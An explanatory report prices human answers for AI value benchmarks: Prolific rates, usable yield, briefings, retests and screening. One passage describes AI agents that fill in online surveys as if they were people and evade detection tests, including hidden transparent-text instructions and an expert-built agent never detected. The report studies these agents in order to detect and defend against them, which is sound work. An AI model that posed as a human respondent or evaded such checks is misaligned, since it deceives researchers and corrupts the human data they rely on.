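# What Reflective Survey Answers Cost: Informed, Delayed and Justified Judgments for Large Value Benchmarks

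## What is being priced, and how the cost is calculated

A value benchmark is a set of moral or value questions with people's answers, which researchers compare with the answers of a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots). Each question, called an *item*, usually describes a situation in a sentence or a paragraph and asks for a rating or a choice. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave one-sentence vignettes to models from six companies. In one, a girl laughs at a student who has forgotten her lines in a school play, and the model must rate the girl's behavior from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

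The human answers often come from crowd workers, people who do short online tasks for pay. The Commonsense Norm Bank, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), holds 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Other collections use what people have already written. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum and 51,776 verdicts from its members, or about 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma they computed the share of people who found the behavior acceptable, asked a model the same question as many times as there were human verdicts, and subtracted one share from the other. If 70 percent of people and 95 percent of the model's answers say "acceptable", the gap is 0.25, which was the average for the GPT models. The gap widened to about 0.34 on the dilemmas that divided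 people most.

Such a gap is only as informative as the human figure in it, and there are reasons to distrust a figure based on quick, single answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people who rate AI outputs often have no settled opinion and construct one on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing raters at random would also flip some narrow majorities, so inconsistency may not account for all of these changes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of the paper's two studies, participants departed from their own usual choice 12 to 14 percent of the time on comparisons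 that split opinion, and at most 1 percent of the time on easy ones.

Slips of this kind don't fully cancel out across a large sample, because random reversals pull every share toward one half. If 80 percent of people think an act wrong and each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being reversed, the survey will tend to show 74 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Surveying more people only makes the estimate of this distorted share more precise. This is part of the case for more considered answers, and that case is strongest for contested items, where the models also do worst.

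### Four ways to ask the same question

The following vignette, 100 words long, can carry all four designs.

> Dana manages a small apartment building. A tenant who has lived there for eleven years has fallen two months behind on the rent after an injury kept him from work. He expects to catch up by the end of summer. Dana has a waiting list of people ready to pay at once, and the owner has left the decision to her. The lease allows her to end the tenancy after a single missed payment. Dana sends the tenant notice to leave within thirty days, and does not tell him that the city runs a relief fund for tenants in his position.

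The question is how wrong it was for Dana to send the notice, on a five-point scale.

Most benchmarks collect *plain answers*. The respondent reads the vignette and picks a point on the scale without being briefed, asked for reasons or asked to reconsider.

To give an *informed answer*, the respondent first reads a factual briefing on the item. For Dana's case, it might state how long the relief fund takes to pay, what share of applicants it accepts, and how an eviction affects a later search for housing. A respondent who assumed the fund pays within a week may judge Dana's silence differently after learning that it takes five months. Someone has to write a briefing for every item, and supplying such facts without hinting at a verdict is harder than it sounds.

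A *justified answer* comes with a stated reason, for example that the tenant knew the terms of the lease when he signed it. If the survey asks for the reason only after the rating, respondents explain a judgment they have already made. Knowing about the request beforehand may also change how they read the vignette.

In a *delayed retest* the same respondent meets Dana again after days or weeks and rates the notice a second time. Researchers usually disguise the repeat. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), who also used pairs of kidney patients, shuffled the order of the patients' features and swapped the patients between left and right. A retest produces a pair of ratings, say a 3 and then a 1, and for pricing, one retested answer means the whole pair. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, their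 average or none of these when the two disagree, and they think it depends on why the person changed.

*Reflective answers* are answers that are informed, justified or retested, and a study can combine these designs. "Reflective" describes only the procedure, because no design guarantees a better judgment. The evidence is mixed on whether extra care changes answers at all.

*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2021) compared plain answers to philosophical thought experiments with answers given under four conditions meant to induce reflection. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before responding, some knew in advance that they would have to explain themselves, some expected double pay for the "right" answer, and some solved a mathematical puzzle first. In the first experiment, 179 people judged whether a woman who reads the correct time off a stopped clock knows what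 time it is. None of the conditions made a detectable difference. In a larger rerun with 264 people, the promise of money shifted answers away from the verdict most philosophers favor, while the demand for reasons again had no clear effect. These cases concern knowledge and the reference of names, and a one-minute wait is a poor substitute for a week, so the result does not settle what would happen with Dana, but it does show that the benefit of reflection cannot be taken for granted.

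Time spent is also not a good sign of quality. Boerstler and colleagues found that, on contested comparisons, people took longer to give answers that departed from their usual choice than answers that matched it. The most likely explanation is that hard items produce both slow and unstable answers.

### Answers and item labels

An *answer* is one person's response to one item. An *item label* is a summary of all the usable answers to that item, such as the share of respondents who call Dana's notice wrong. For example, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed 132 people on 20 moral scenarios and used the proportion who chose the rule-breaking action in each version of a scenario as the human reference point for that version. A model is then compared with that single proportion rather than with each person's choice.

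*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark's human data as a matrix of N items with K responses each. Researchers commonly collapse this matrix into a single column of N labels. Here, K counts only usable answers, so a benchmark of N items needs N × K of them.

People often use "label" to mean either a single answer or an item with all its answers. A proposal to collect "5,000 reflective labels" may mean 5,000 answers, which cover 50 items at K = 100, or 5,000 items with 100 answers each, which is 500,000 answers. The second always costs K times as much as the first. Even if every answer were a plain one at about $0.16, the totals would be roughly $780 and $78,000.

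All worked examples below use K = 100 responses per item because Homan and colleagues found that 5 to 10 were too few for many common comparisons between models. However, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports cases where 40 were enough.

### The cost formula

The calculation starts from a single answer that the researcher can keep:

**cost per usable answer = hourly cost × time per answer ÷ usable yield**

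The hourly cost is everything the researcher pays for an hour of a respondent's time, including fees. The reference case uses the prices in *What is your pricing?*, a page from Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. The respondent receives $12 an hour, and Prolific charges academic users a fee of one third of that, for a total of $16 an hour.

In the reference case, a respondent takes 35 seconds to read a 100-word vignette and answer one rating question. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, estimates from 190 studies that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the vignette about Dana takes 25 seconds to read, which leaves about ten seconds to read the question and choose an answer. Shorter material takes less time. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, the median response to a compact list of patient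 features took 5 to 7 seconds.

A plain answer therefore costs 35 ÷ 3,600 × $16, or about $0.16, before losses. A hundred answers per item cost about $16.

In real sessions, participants are also paid for time when they aren't answering items. In the survey behind *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), participants read a project description, gave consent, learned the concepts and completed a practice question before the main task. Five minutes of this preparation, spread over 20 items, would add 15 seconds to each answer. The reference figure of 35 seconds excludes this time, so a budget for an actual study has to add it.

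*Usable yield* is the share of people who start a study and end with answers that can be kept. With a yield of 0.9, the cost of a plain answer rises from $0.156 to $0.173; with a yield of 0.5, it doubles. Some losses cost more than others. The survey just mentioned paid every participant who finished £1.95 for a median of 14 minutes, but the analysis kept only those who passed at least two of three attention checks, so it paid for some answers that were not used. Prolific, by contrast, does not charge for people who withdraw or run out of time. Dividing by the full yield is therefore conservative, since it somewhat overstates the cost of a single-session study there.

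The next step moves from answers to items:

**cost per item = K × cost per usable answer + fixed cost of preparing the item**

The fixed cost covers work done once per item, however many people respond: writing and checking the vignette and, for informed answers, researching and writing the briefing. If preparing an item costs $50, that adds $0.50 to each answer at K = 100 but $5 at K = 10, so briefings raise the cost per answer most for benchmarks with few answers per item. *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) addresses the same problem for search engines by dividing an evaluation budget between preparing search topics and judging documents for each topic. In one of its scenarios, where preparation took longer, 120 topics used up the whole budget and left no time for judging documents.

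The whole benchmark is then a multiplication:

**benchmark cost = N × cost per item**

The reflective designs raise different terms in the cost calculation. A briefing increases the time per answer and adds to the fixed cost. Asking for reasons also increases the time, and it lowers the yield when respondents quit or type something useless. A delayed retest roughly doubles the time because each retested answer consists of two ratings. Some respondents also drop out between sessions.

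Dropout between rounds of data collection, or *waves*, has to be accounted for wave by wave, because somebody who leaves after the first wave is paid only for that wave. Suppose that 100 people rate Dana's notice, 80 return a week later, and 72 of those pass the checks in both waves. The researcher has paid for 180 ratings of 35 seconds each, which is 1.75 hours or $28. That comes to $0.39 for each of the 72 retested answers. Dividing the cost of 70 seconds by a yield of 0.72 would give $0.43, which is too high because it includes second ratings that 20 people never made.

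The difference grows with the number of waves. Keswani and colleagues invited people to five sessions, and 1,410 took part. Excluding everyone who failed an attention check, 404 people completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The yield is therefore 29 percent if three sessions are enough and 9 percent if all five are required, but most of the people missing from the final count were paid for fewer than five sessions.

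### Throughput

Money is one limit on a benchmark, and the supply of willing people is another. *Throughput* is the number of usable answers a design delivers per day or week from a given pool. For a study of fixed length the total is:

**usable answers = people available × items per person per session × sessions × usable yield**

The daily or weekly rate is the total number of answers divided by the length of the study. With 200 people, 40 items each, one session and a yield of 0.9, the total is 7,200 answers, enough to label 72 items at K = 100 answers per item. At 35 seconds per item, each person would spend about 23 minutes answering.

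A demanding schedule can produce far fewer answers than planned. In their larger study, Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for ten sessions of 60 comparisons each, which would have produced 49,200 answers. Only 29 people, or 35 percent, answered all 600 comparisons. A design that requires complete records could therefore use only 17,400 answers from the two weeks, or 8,700 a week. Boerstler and colleagues kept anyone with at least 300 answers, which raised the number of people to 52 and the total to at least 24,300 answers. Only six of the comparisons were repeated in every session, so the retest data cover just those six items.

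The formula does not show a further condition, that each person counts only once toward an item's label. K = 100 therefore requires at least 100 different people per item, and more to cover losses. Fifty respondents who each rated 1,000 vignettes would produce 50,000 answers but complete no labels, because no vignette would have more than 50 raters.

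## Plain crowd answers as the baseline price

The reference price of 16 cents for a plain answer assumes an academic researcher who pays $12 an hour on Prolific and keeps every answer. A different employer, rate or platform changes the price somewhat, but the share of answers worth keeping can change it much more.

### What the platforms charge

The reference case uses Prolific's recommended rate of $12 an hour, but researchers may pay as little as $8. Companies also pay a fee of 42.857 percent of the reward, while universities and non-profits pay one third. An hour of a respondent's time costs an academic between $10.67 and $16, and a company between $11.43 and $17.14. At 35 seconds per answer, a plain answer to Dana's vignette costs 10 to 17 cents. Some researchers also owe VAT, but only on the fee.

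The hourly rate on Prolific is a fixed reward divided by the researcher's estimate of how long the study will take. Everyone who finishes receives the same reward, however long they took. Prolific then calculates the hourly rate again using the median time people actually took, and if it is below $8, the researcher has to top up the reward. The researcher gets no refund if people finish early. A short pilot is therefore worth its cost, particularly for reflective designs, whose length is hard to estimate.

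Long sessions may also need a higher rate. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025), who estimate that avoiding a skewed sample requires paying roughly $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 for studies of 30 minutes. The academic fee raises $16 to $21.33, which makes a plain answer cost 21 cents. Prolific has an interest in this advice because it earns a percentage of what researchers pay. *Caution when Crowdsourcing* (OConnell, Bautista and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies that disagree about whether higher pay improves data quality. One found that higher wages reduced dropout but did not improve the answers, while the other tied data quality to pay.

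On Prolific, participants who give up or run out of time cost nothing, but each person a study screens out as ineligible costs at least $0.14. Those who finish usually get the full reward, even if the researcher then discards their answers. Researchers can refuse payment for failed attention checks or implausible speed, but only under Prolific's conditions, so they still pay for any answers they exclude under stricter rules.

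Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), the best-known alternative, closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs* (2026). Its *Pricing* page still lists the fee, which was 20 percent of the reward, plus another 20 percent for any task assigned to ten or more people. The fee for a benchmark with 100 answers per item would have been the full 40 percent, more than Prolific charges academics. MTurk looked cheap mainly because it had no minimum wage. Many published cost figures come from MTurk studies and are a poor guide to a budget today.

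Prolific and MTurk are both *opt-in* sources, since people sign themselves up. A probability-based panel instead invites people drawn at random from the population, for example from a list of home addresses. Operators of these panels usually quote a price for each study, which a researcher has to convert into a price per answer. If a panel charged $30 for each person who completed 20 items (an illustrative figure), a plain answer would cost $1.50, almost ten times the reference price.

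The extra money partly buys confidence that respondents are who they claim to be. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* surveyed 11,114 people from an opt-in marketplace in November 2024 and tested three ways of screening the same sample. Of these respondents, 82 percent passed trap questions, 52 percent passed an automated screening system, and only 36 percent could be matched to a voter file. The last figure overstates the problem because real people can be missing from voter files. Depending on which test a researcher trusts, each accepted respondent costs between 1.2 and 2.8 times the advertised price.

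### Why the cheapest answer is not the cheapest usable one

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, ran the same survey on several platforms and calculated what they had paid per high-quality respondent. The 106-item survey contained five attention checks, questions that anyone reading properly should get right. Respondents had to recall a color mentioned in the consent form, leave a text box empty, select "strongly agree" when told to, multiply three by four, and not claim to have red-blue colorblindness, which does not exist.

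To count as high-quality, a respondent could fail at most one of these checks. They also needed a unique worker ID, internet address and location, and had to spend at least three minutes on the survey. Any comment they left at the end had to make sense. They also had to leave unticked a box saying that their data should count as low-quality. Ticking it did not affect their pay.

| Platform | Cost per respondent | High-quality share | Cost per high-quality respondent |
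|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk | $1.15 | 26% | $4.36 |
| CloudResearch | $1.24 | 62% | $2.00 |
| Prolific | $1.29 | 68% | $1.90 |
| Qualtrics | $4.35 | 53% | $8.17 |

Of the four paid sources, MTurk cost the least per respondent, but it cost more than twice as much as Prolific per respondent who met the quality standard. For every MTurk respondent who met it, Douglas and colleagues paid for almost three who did not. A pool of psychology students cost nothing, but recruiting them took 14 weeks and only 53 percent met the standard.

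The ranking is more useful than the dollar figures, which are now too low. Douglas and colleagues paid $0.96 for a survey that took the median Prolific respondent more than ten minutes. That is about $5.50 an hour, which Prolific would no longer allow. At the reference rate of $16 an hour, the same survey would cost $2.78 per respondent and $4.09 per high-quality respondent. The CloudResearch figure is also out of date because it came from a service that filtered MTurk's workers.

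The standard is also strict. On Prolific, more than 98 percent of respondents passed each attention check. Most of the losses came from the other criteria: 10 percent shared a location with someone else, 10 percent finished in under three minutes, and 14 percent did not vouch for their own data. Two honest people can share a location, so a value benchmark could reasonably keep more than 68 percent of respondents.

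O'Connell and colleagues found an even wider gap between the platforms in data from April 2022. They recruited people aged 18 to 25 and, unlike Douglas and colleagues, did not require a good record on earlier studies. After they removed people with the wrong age, nonsensical or duplicated text, inconsistent ratings or impossible body measurements, 44 percent of the Prolific sample and 10 percent of the MTurk sample remained. Each high-quality participant cost $6.40 on Prolific and $33 on MTurk. More than a third of the MTurk sample had reported an age outside the range, although the researchers had paid an extra $0.50 per person to recruit only 18- to 25-year-olds.

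The largest recent comparison is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), with 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It separates direct panels, which recruit their own members, from marketplaces, which pool respondents from many suppliers. Direct panels charged more per respondent but were the cheapest source once the researchers required a minimum level of quality. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), gives a cost per quality respondent of $8.26 on direct panels and $74.43 on marketplaces, at what the letter calls a 90 percent quality threshold. Prolific is a direct panel and paid for the study. The two independent comparisons also favor direct panels on this measure, but the ninefold difference probably depends a good deal on where the threshold is set.

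### What two value datasets paid

Researchers rarely publish what a dataset cost, but some disclose enough to calculate it. Two such datasets, both large, contain people's ratings of chatbot responses, often on contested moral and political subjects. The task resembles judging moral vignettes, since people read a short text and judge it by their own values.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific. Participants completed a survey about themselves and their values, then held up to six conversations with AI models and scored the responses on a sliding scale. They received £9 an hour, which Prolific treats as equivalent to $12, and took 70 minutes on average. The total of 1,750 hours would cost $28,000 at the reference rate of $16 an hour.

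The participants scored 68,371 responses at about $0.41 each, two and a half times the reference price for a plain answer. The hourly rate is the same, but each score accounted for 92 seconds of paid time because participants also filled in the survey, wrote their own prompts, waited for the models and commented on every conversation. The cost per exchange (one message from the participant and the responses to it) was $1.03.

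PRISM's participants chose what to ask, so each prompt has only one respondent and the dataset has no item labels in this report's sense. If 100 people had responded to the same prompt at $1.03 each, the item would have cost $103, compared with about $16 for Dana's vignette.

Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), earned far more, between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education. The 3,603 annotators, in five countries, made 233,319 comparisons. In each comparison they picked the best of four chatbot responses, and in 44 percent of them they also explained their choice.

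At those rates, each minute spent on a comparison costs $0.47 to $1.50. If the average comparison took one minute, the annotators' pay totaled between $109,000 and $350,000, and if it took two minutes, twice that. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts, so each of these prompts would have cost at least $4.70 to $15 for every minute that each person spent on it. Even a 35-second plain answer would cost $0.27 to $0.88 at this pay. The money also paid for a training phase, attention tests and human audits of the written explanations, so some of the premium went toward getting a larger share of usable answers.

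### Bots and chatbot-written answers

Attention checks were designed to catch careless people, and AI systems pass most of them. *AI agents*, which are programs that can complete an entire survey by themselves, are easy to confuse with *chatbot-assisted answering*, in which a person pastes some of the questions into a chatbot and submits its answers.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked mainly for AI agents. They tried 12 detection tests on agents and on 211 people surveyed in person, and kept the five that agents often failed and people almost never did. One test looked for unnatural typing and pasting, and others hid instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people do not see. They then ran the survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each. The last column below converts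 each platform's failure rate into the number of extra answers a researcher would have to buy for every 100 kept.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test | Extra answers per 100 kept |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% | 2 |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 6 |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 9 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 12 |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 13 |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 17 |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% | 24 |
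| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 69 |

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant. The Prolific-funded study found much lower rates, with agents making up 11 to 16 percent of responses on MTurk and at most 1 percent everywhere else. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. The Prolific study used a tool built to recognize automated software, whereas a person who pastes in text from elsewhere can fail the typing test of Zhang and colleagues without being an agent.

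That tool correctly sorted 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier built an agent that passed standard survey checks, objected that outsiders cannot verify the result because Prolific has not released the tool.

Estimates of chatbot-assisted answering vary even more. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey with several free-text questions in July and August 2025. They flagged 8 percent of respondents on Prolific and 83.7 percent on MTurk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting that they used AI. Each group had about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents four respondents. The rate was 2 percent in a ten-minute version on Prolific and zero in a version that asked people not to use AI.

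In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to the workers' 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, rather than guessing AI use from typing behavior. ChatGPT had helped with 1 percent of the submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, since most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, since the study included only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly.

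Some tasks attract more AI help than the average across all kinds of studies. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review, puts reported use at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work. Sehgal and colleagues also found more assistance in longer and better-paid submissions. Both findings are a concern for reflective designs, which take longer and often require written reasons.

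Asking only for ratings does not remove the risk. Of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 53 percent involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55 percent involved attitudes, preferences or similar personal judgments. This is especially damaging in a value benchmark, because the human answers are supposed to be independent of the models compared with them. If respondents pass on a chatbot's verdict on Dana, the benchmark will overstate how closely the models match human judgment.

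### What screening costs

The checks are cheap. A session of 40 vignettes at 35 seconds each takes 23 minutes and costs $6.22. Five check questions of ten seconds each add $0.22, or about half a cent per answer. Recording keystrokes takes no extra time from respondents, but someone has to set it up and review the results.

Most of the expense comes from paying for answers that the researcher then discards. If one respondent in ten fails at the end of the session, the wasted pay adds $0.69 to the cost of each of the other nine, or 1.7 cents per answer. If the researcher could screen out the same person at the start for Prolific's minimum screen-out payment, the waste would be about two cents per remaining *respondent*. Early screening is therefore worth a good deal of effort where the platform's rules permit it, but some signs of AI use appear only once people start writing.

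Researchers hardly ever refuse to pay for answers they discard, although in principle they could. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers paid for 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. Even where the instructions explicitly banned AI, researchers paid for all 60 of the assisted submissions on which they made a decision. A budget should therefore assume that discarded answers cost as much as good ones.

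Free text costs more to screen because someone usually has to read it. Twenty seconds of reading at $16 an hour adds nine cents, more than half the price of a plain answer. Readers also make mistakes. In Xu and Malkin's study, two raters read every respondent's text and judged 11 of the people flagged by the pasting and self-report rules to be genuine. When Xu and Malkin blocked copy and paste on MTurk, 29 percent of respondents still gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation.

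Identifying workers who repeatedly submit assisted answers may be a better investment. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5 percent of workers made 64 percent of the assisted submissions, and excluding those workers would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. Platforms would mostly have to do this, because a single research team sees too little of any one worker's activity to identify them.

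The platforms reply that careless and dishonest people are the bigger problem. CloudResearch's *AI bots and the real threat to online research data quality* puts the share of fraudulent or unusable responses in online surveys at 30 to 40 percent and attributes most of them to organized groups of people. CloudResearch sells protection against such fraud. Prolific points to its identity checks, and Bradley promises researchers twice the cost of any response found to come from an AI agent. Prolific has offered a check for chatbot-written text since May 2025, but Sehgal and colleagues note that it covers only open-ended questions, so it misses chatbot-assisted ratings.

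Agents may also become harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues had an expert with full knowledge of their tests build one, and they never detected it. It cost $6.23 to run per survey and earned only $1, so using it would have lost money. Such agents could become profitable if they get cheap enough to run, and Zhang and colleagues warn that keeping online data valid may make it more expensive to collect.

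It seems reasonable to assume that 90 percent of plain ratings on Prolific in late 2026 are usable, since about 6 percent of respondents fail AI tests and a few percent more fail ordinary attention checks. At that rate, the baseline price of a usable plain answer is 17 cents, or about $17 for an item with 100 answers. A researcher who applied the full standard of Douglas and colleagues and again kept only 68 percent would pay 23 cents per usable answer.

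## Informed answers: the cost of reading and of writing the briefings

For informed answers, the researcher pays respondents to read a briefing and somebody else to write it.

### The price of reading

A 400-word briefing takes 101 seconds to read at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute. This lengthens the reference answer from 35 to 136 seconds and raises its cost from $0.16 to $0.60. Each further 100 words adds 25 seconds and 11 cents per answer, or about $11 for an item with 100 answers.

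Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the same briefing takes them between 80 and 137 seconds. On a platform that pays everyone the same reward, slow reading raises the cost only if the typical respondent is slow. Older adults and people who read English as a second language are slower on average, which matters for a benchmark meant to represent them. If the typical respondent read at 175 words a minute, the whole answer, including the vignette, would take about 181 seconds and cost $0.81. At 300 words a minute, it would cost $0.49.

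Textbooks long gave 300 words a minute as the normal reading speed, and a budget based on that figure would allow a fifth too little time for the briefing. Carver, a reading researcher whose work Brysbaert reviews, thought that people switch between speeds according to their purpose, from about 200 words a minute when they expect a test to 450 when they skim. Brysbaert finds no evidence for such separate speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. If Carver was right, a respondent who expected questions about the briefing would need 120 seconds to read it, which would add less than ten cents to the cost.

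Two studies from one research group show how much extra reading has cost. Both recruited participants on Prolific at $15 an hour. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions, such as how someone would feel after passing a test on the second try. They collected 5,000 ratings and 1,530 answers to full multiple-choice questions for $1,052, or $0.16 per response.

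In the follow-up, *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) added rationales, short arguments for or against an answer, to 200 of the same question-answer pairs. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the rationales, which were limited to two sentences. Five people rated each pair with the supporting rationale, five with the opposing one and five with both. These 3,000 ratings cost $1,000, or $0.33 each, about twice the earlier price.

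Reading time explains only part of the 17-cent rise in price. The rationales in one published pair are about 50 words each. If that length is typical, the average rating came with about 67 words of extra text, which takes 17 seconds to read and costs 7 cents at $15 an hour. The other 10 cents may have paid for time spent weighing the arguments, or the researchers may have set a generous reward. The comparison is also rough, because the ratings without rationales came from the earlier study rather than a new group, and that study's bill covers a second task. Even so, a budget based on reading speed alone probably understates what an informed answer costs.

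### Sharing a briefing between items

A respondent who answers several related items in one session needs to read their shared briefing only once. If five items share a 400-word briefing, the average reading time per answer falls from 101 seconds to 20.

| Items that share the briefing | Seconds per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 | $0.60 |
| 2 | 85 | $0.38 |
| 5 | 55 | $0.24 |
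| 10 | 45 | $0.20 |
| 20 | 40 | $0.18 |

Most of the saving comes from the first five items. Going from five to ten saves less than five cents more.

Whether cases can share a briefing depends on what the benchmark is about. In a benchmark on housing policy, one text about relief funds and the effects of an eviction could serve Dana's case and four others about missed rent and eviction. The kidney comparisons that Boerstler and Keswani studied would suit sharing even better, since one page on transplants and waiting lists could cover hundreds of pairs of patients.

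A collection of unrelated vignettes offers no such saving. Some need no briefing, because it is hard to think of a fact that would change anyone's view of the girl who laughs at a classmate's forgotten lines. The expensive benchmarks are those in which each item depends on its own technical facts and so needs its own 400-word briefing, as when a vignette about a doctor's unusual prescription is followed by one about a farmer's choice of pesticide.

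Sharing one briefing across five cases also has drawbacks. A mistake in the briefing distorts five labels instead of one, and people who judge five eviction cases in a row may try to be consistent with their first answer.

Shared material costs more per item when few items share it, as in the survey behind *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. Participants spent an average of 305 seconds on training and 363 seconds on the main part, which contained only two dilemmas. At the reference rate, the training would cost $1.36 per person, or 68 cents per dilemma. The training taught concepts rather than facts about a case, but the cost of a briefing is calculated the same way.

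### A policy survey with briefings

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has run surveys with briefings for years. In its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults considered six proposals for regulating AI. They first read general background. For most proposals, they then read a description followed by arguments on both sides, and rated how convincing each argument was. Many arguments concern consequences. One is that compulsory testing would raise costs for businesses, which would pass them on to consumers. Another describes people who lost wages, and in some cases their homes, after a program wrongly accused them of fraud. At the end of each part, respondents rated how acceptable the proposal was and said whether they favored it.

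Six of the survey's 40 questions ask for a final verdict, and another 26 ask about the arguments. The introduction gives an expected completion time of about 20 minutes, which at the reference rate would cost $5.33 per person, or $0.89 per verdict. The program recruited through opt-in panels rather than Prolific, so its actual cost will have been different.

Twenty minutes also looks too short for anyone who reads everything, so $0.89 is probably somewhat low. The questionnaire contains roughly 4,000 words of background, proposals and arguments, which take 17 minutes to read at average speed. That leaves three minutes for 40 questions and the respondent's personal details.

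The designers reduced the reading somewhat by using the same material for more than one proposal. All six proposals share an introduction, and the proposal to audit AI programs already in use has no arguments of its own. It comes right after ten arguments about testing programs before release, most of which also apply to audits.

The program disqualified anyone who went through the first quarter of the survey at roughly three times the average reading speed, to remove people who were not reading. It also used an attention check and an honesty question whose options included having won an Olympic gold medal in the past week. For a 400-word briefing, the speed limit would accept anyone who stayed for at least 34 seconds, so it catches people who click straight through but misses most of those who skim.

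### Skimming, timers and quizzes

Voice of the People, the program's partner organization, says online surveys have the advantage of letting respondents take all the time they need to read and reread. But phone users who opened news articles of at least 1,000 words in September 2015 spent an average of only 123 seconds on each, according to Pew Research Center (2016), which is enough time to read about 490 words.

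Informed answers look cheaper than they are when people skim the briefing. If the median person in a pilot spends 20 seconds on a 400-word briefing, an answer takes 55 seconds and seems to cost $0.24. That is the same as the cost per answer when five items share a briefing that people really read, but the skimmed briefing produces something close to a plain answer. It is safer to set the reward from reading speed and to treat a much shorter pilot time as a warning that people are skimming.

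In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to review the privacy policy of a children's learning app and decide whether to accept it. The policy is roughly 1,000 words long and would take more than four minutes to read. Parents who saw it as plain text had to scroll to the end, but they spent a median of ten seconds on it. Of these parents, 17 percent answered at least five of six questions correctly in a quiz afterward, yet 82 percent agreed that they understood the app's privacy terms. Asking respondents whether they have understood a briefing therefore cannot replace testing them.

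Privacy policies are an extreme case, since people are used to clicking past them and the researchers did not tell participants beforehand that the study was about the policy. People who know they are being paid to read a briefing would presumably read more of it. How much more is uncertain, and someone who spends well over ten seconds but less than four minutes may still be skimming.

The other five groups saw the same policy with added aids. Some versions highlighted the important terms or explained them in simpler language. Others divided the policy into six sections, or followed it with seven illustrated slides, and kept people on each section or slide for at least five seconds. The last column below is the median time for the review and quiz together, priced at $16 an hour and divided by the share who passed.

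| How the policy appeared | Median review time | At least 5 of 6 right | Cost per person who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 s | 17% | $3.12 |
| Highlighted | 8 s | 19% | $2.82 |
| Highlighted, with explanations | 39 s | 21% | $2.50 |
| Highlighted, in timed sections | 55 s | 31% | $2.35 |
| Highlighted, in timed sections, with explanations | 51 s | 15% | $4.23 |
| Plain text, then timed slides | 70 s | 42% | $1.62 |

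Minimum times kept people on the page but did not reliably help them learn. The slides produced the highest pass rate, and one of the versions with timed sections produced the lowest. After Ma and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, no aid had a statistically significant advantage over plain text, so the ranking by cost is only suggestive. The slides may have done well because people saw the important terms twice. If so, a benchmark might gain more from a short recap of the three or four most important facts than from a timer.

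A timer adds little to the cost if the reward already covers the full reading time, because it mainly stops people from finishing early. For a 400-word briefing, a minimum of 101 seconds would delay everyone who reads faster than average. A minimum of 80 seconds would not delay people who read 300 words a minute, and it would still stop most skimming. Neither minimum shows whether the person is looking at the page. Delays and extra text also annoy people. In the plain-text group, 17 percent felt that the time was a burden, compared with 44 percent of those who had timed sections with explanations.

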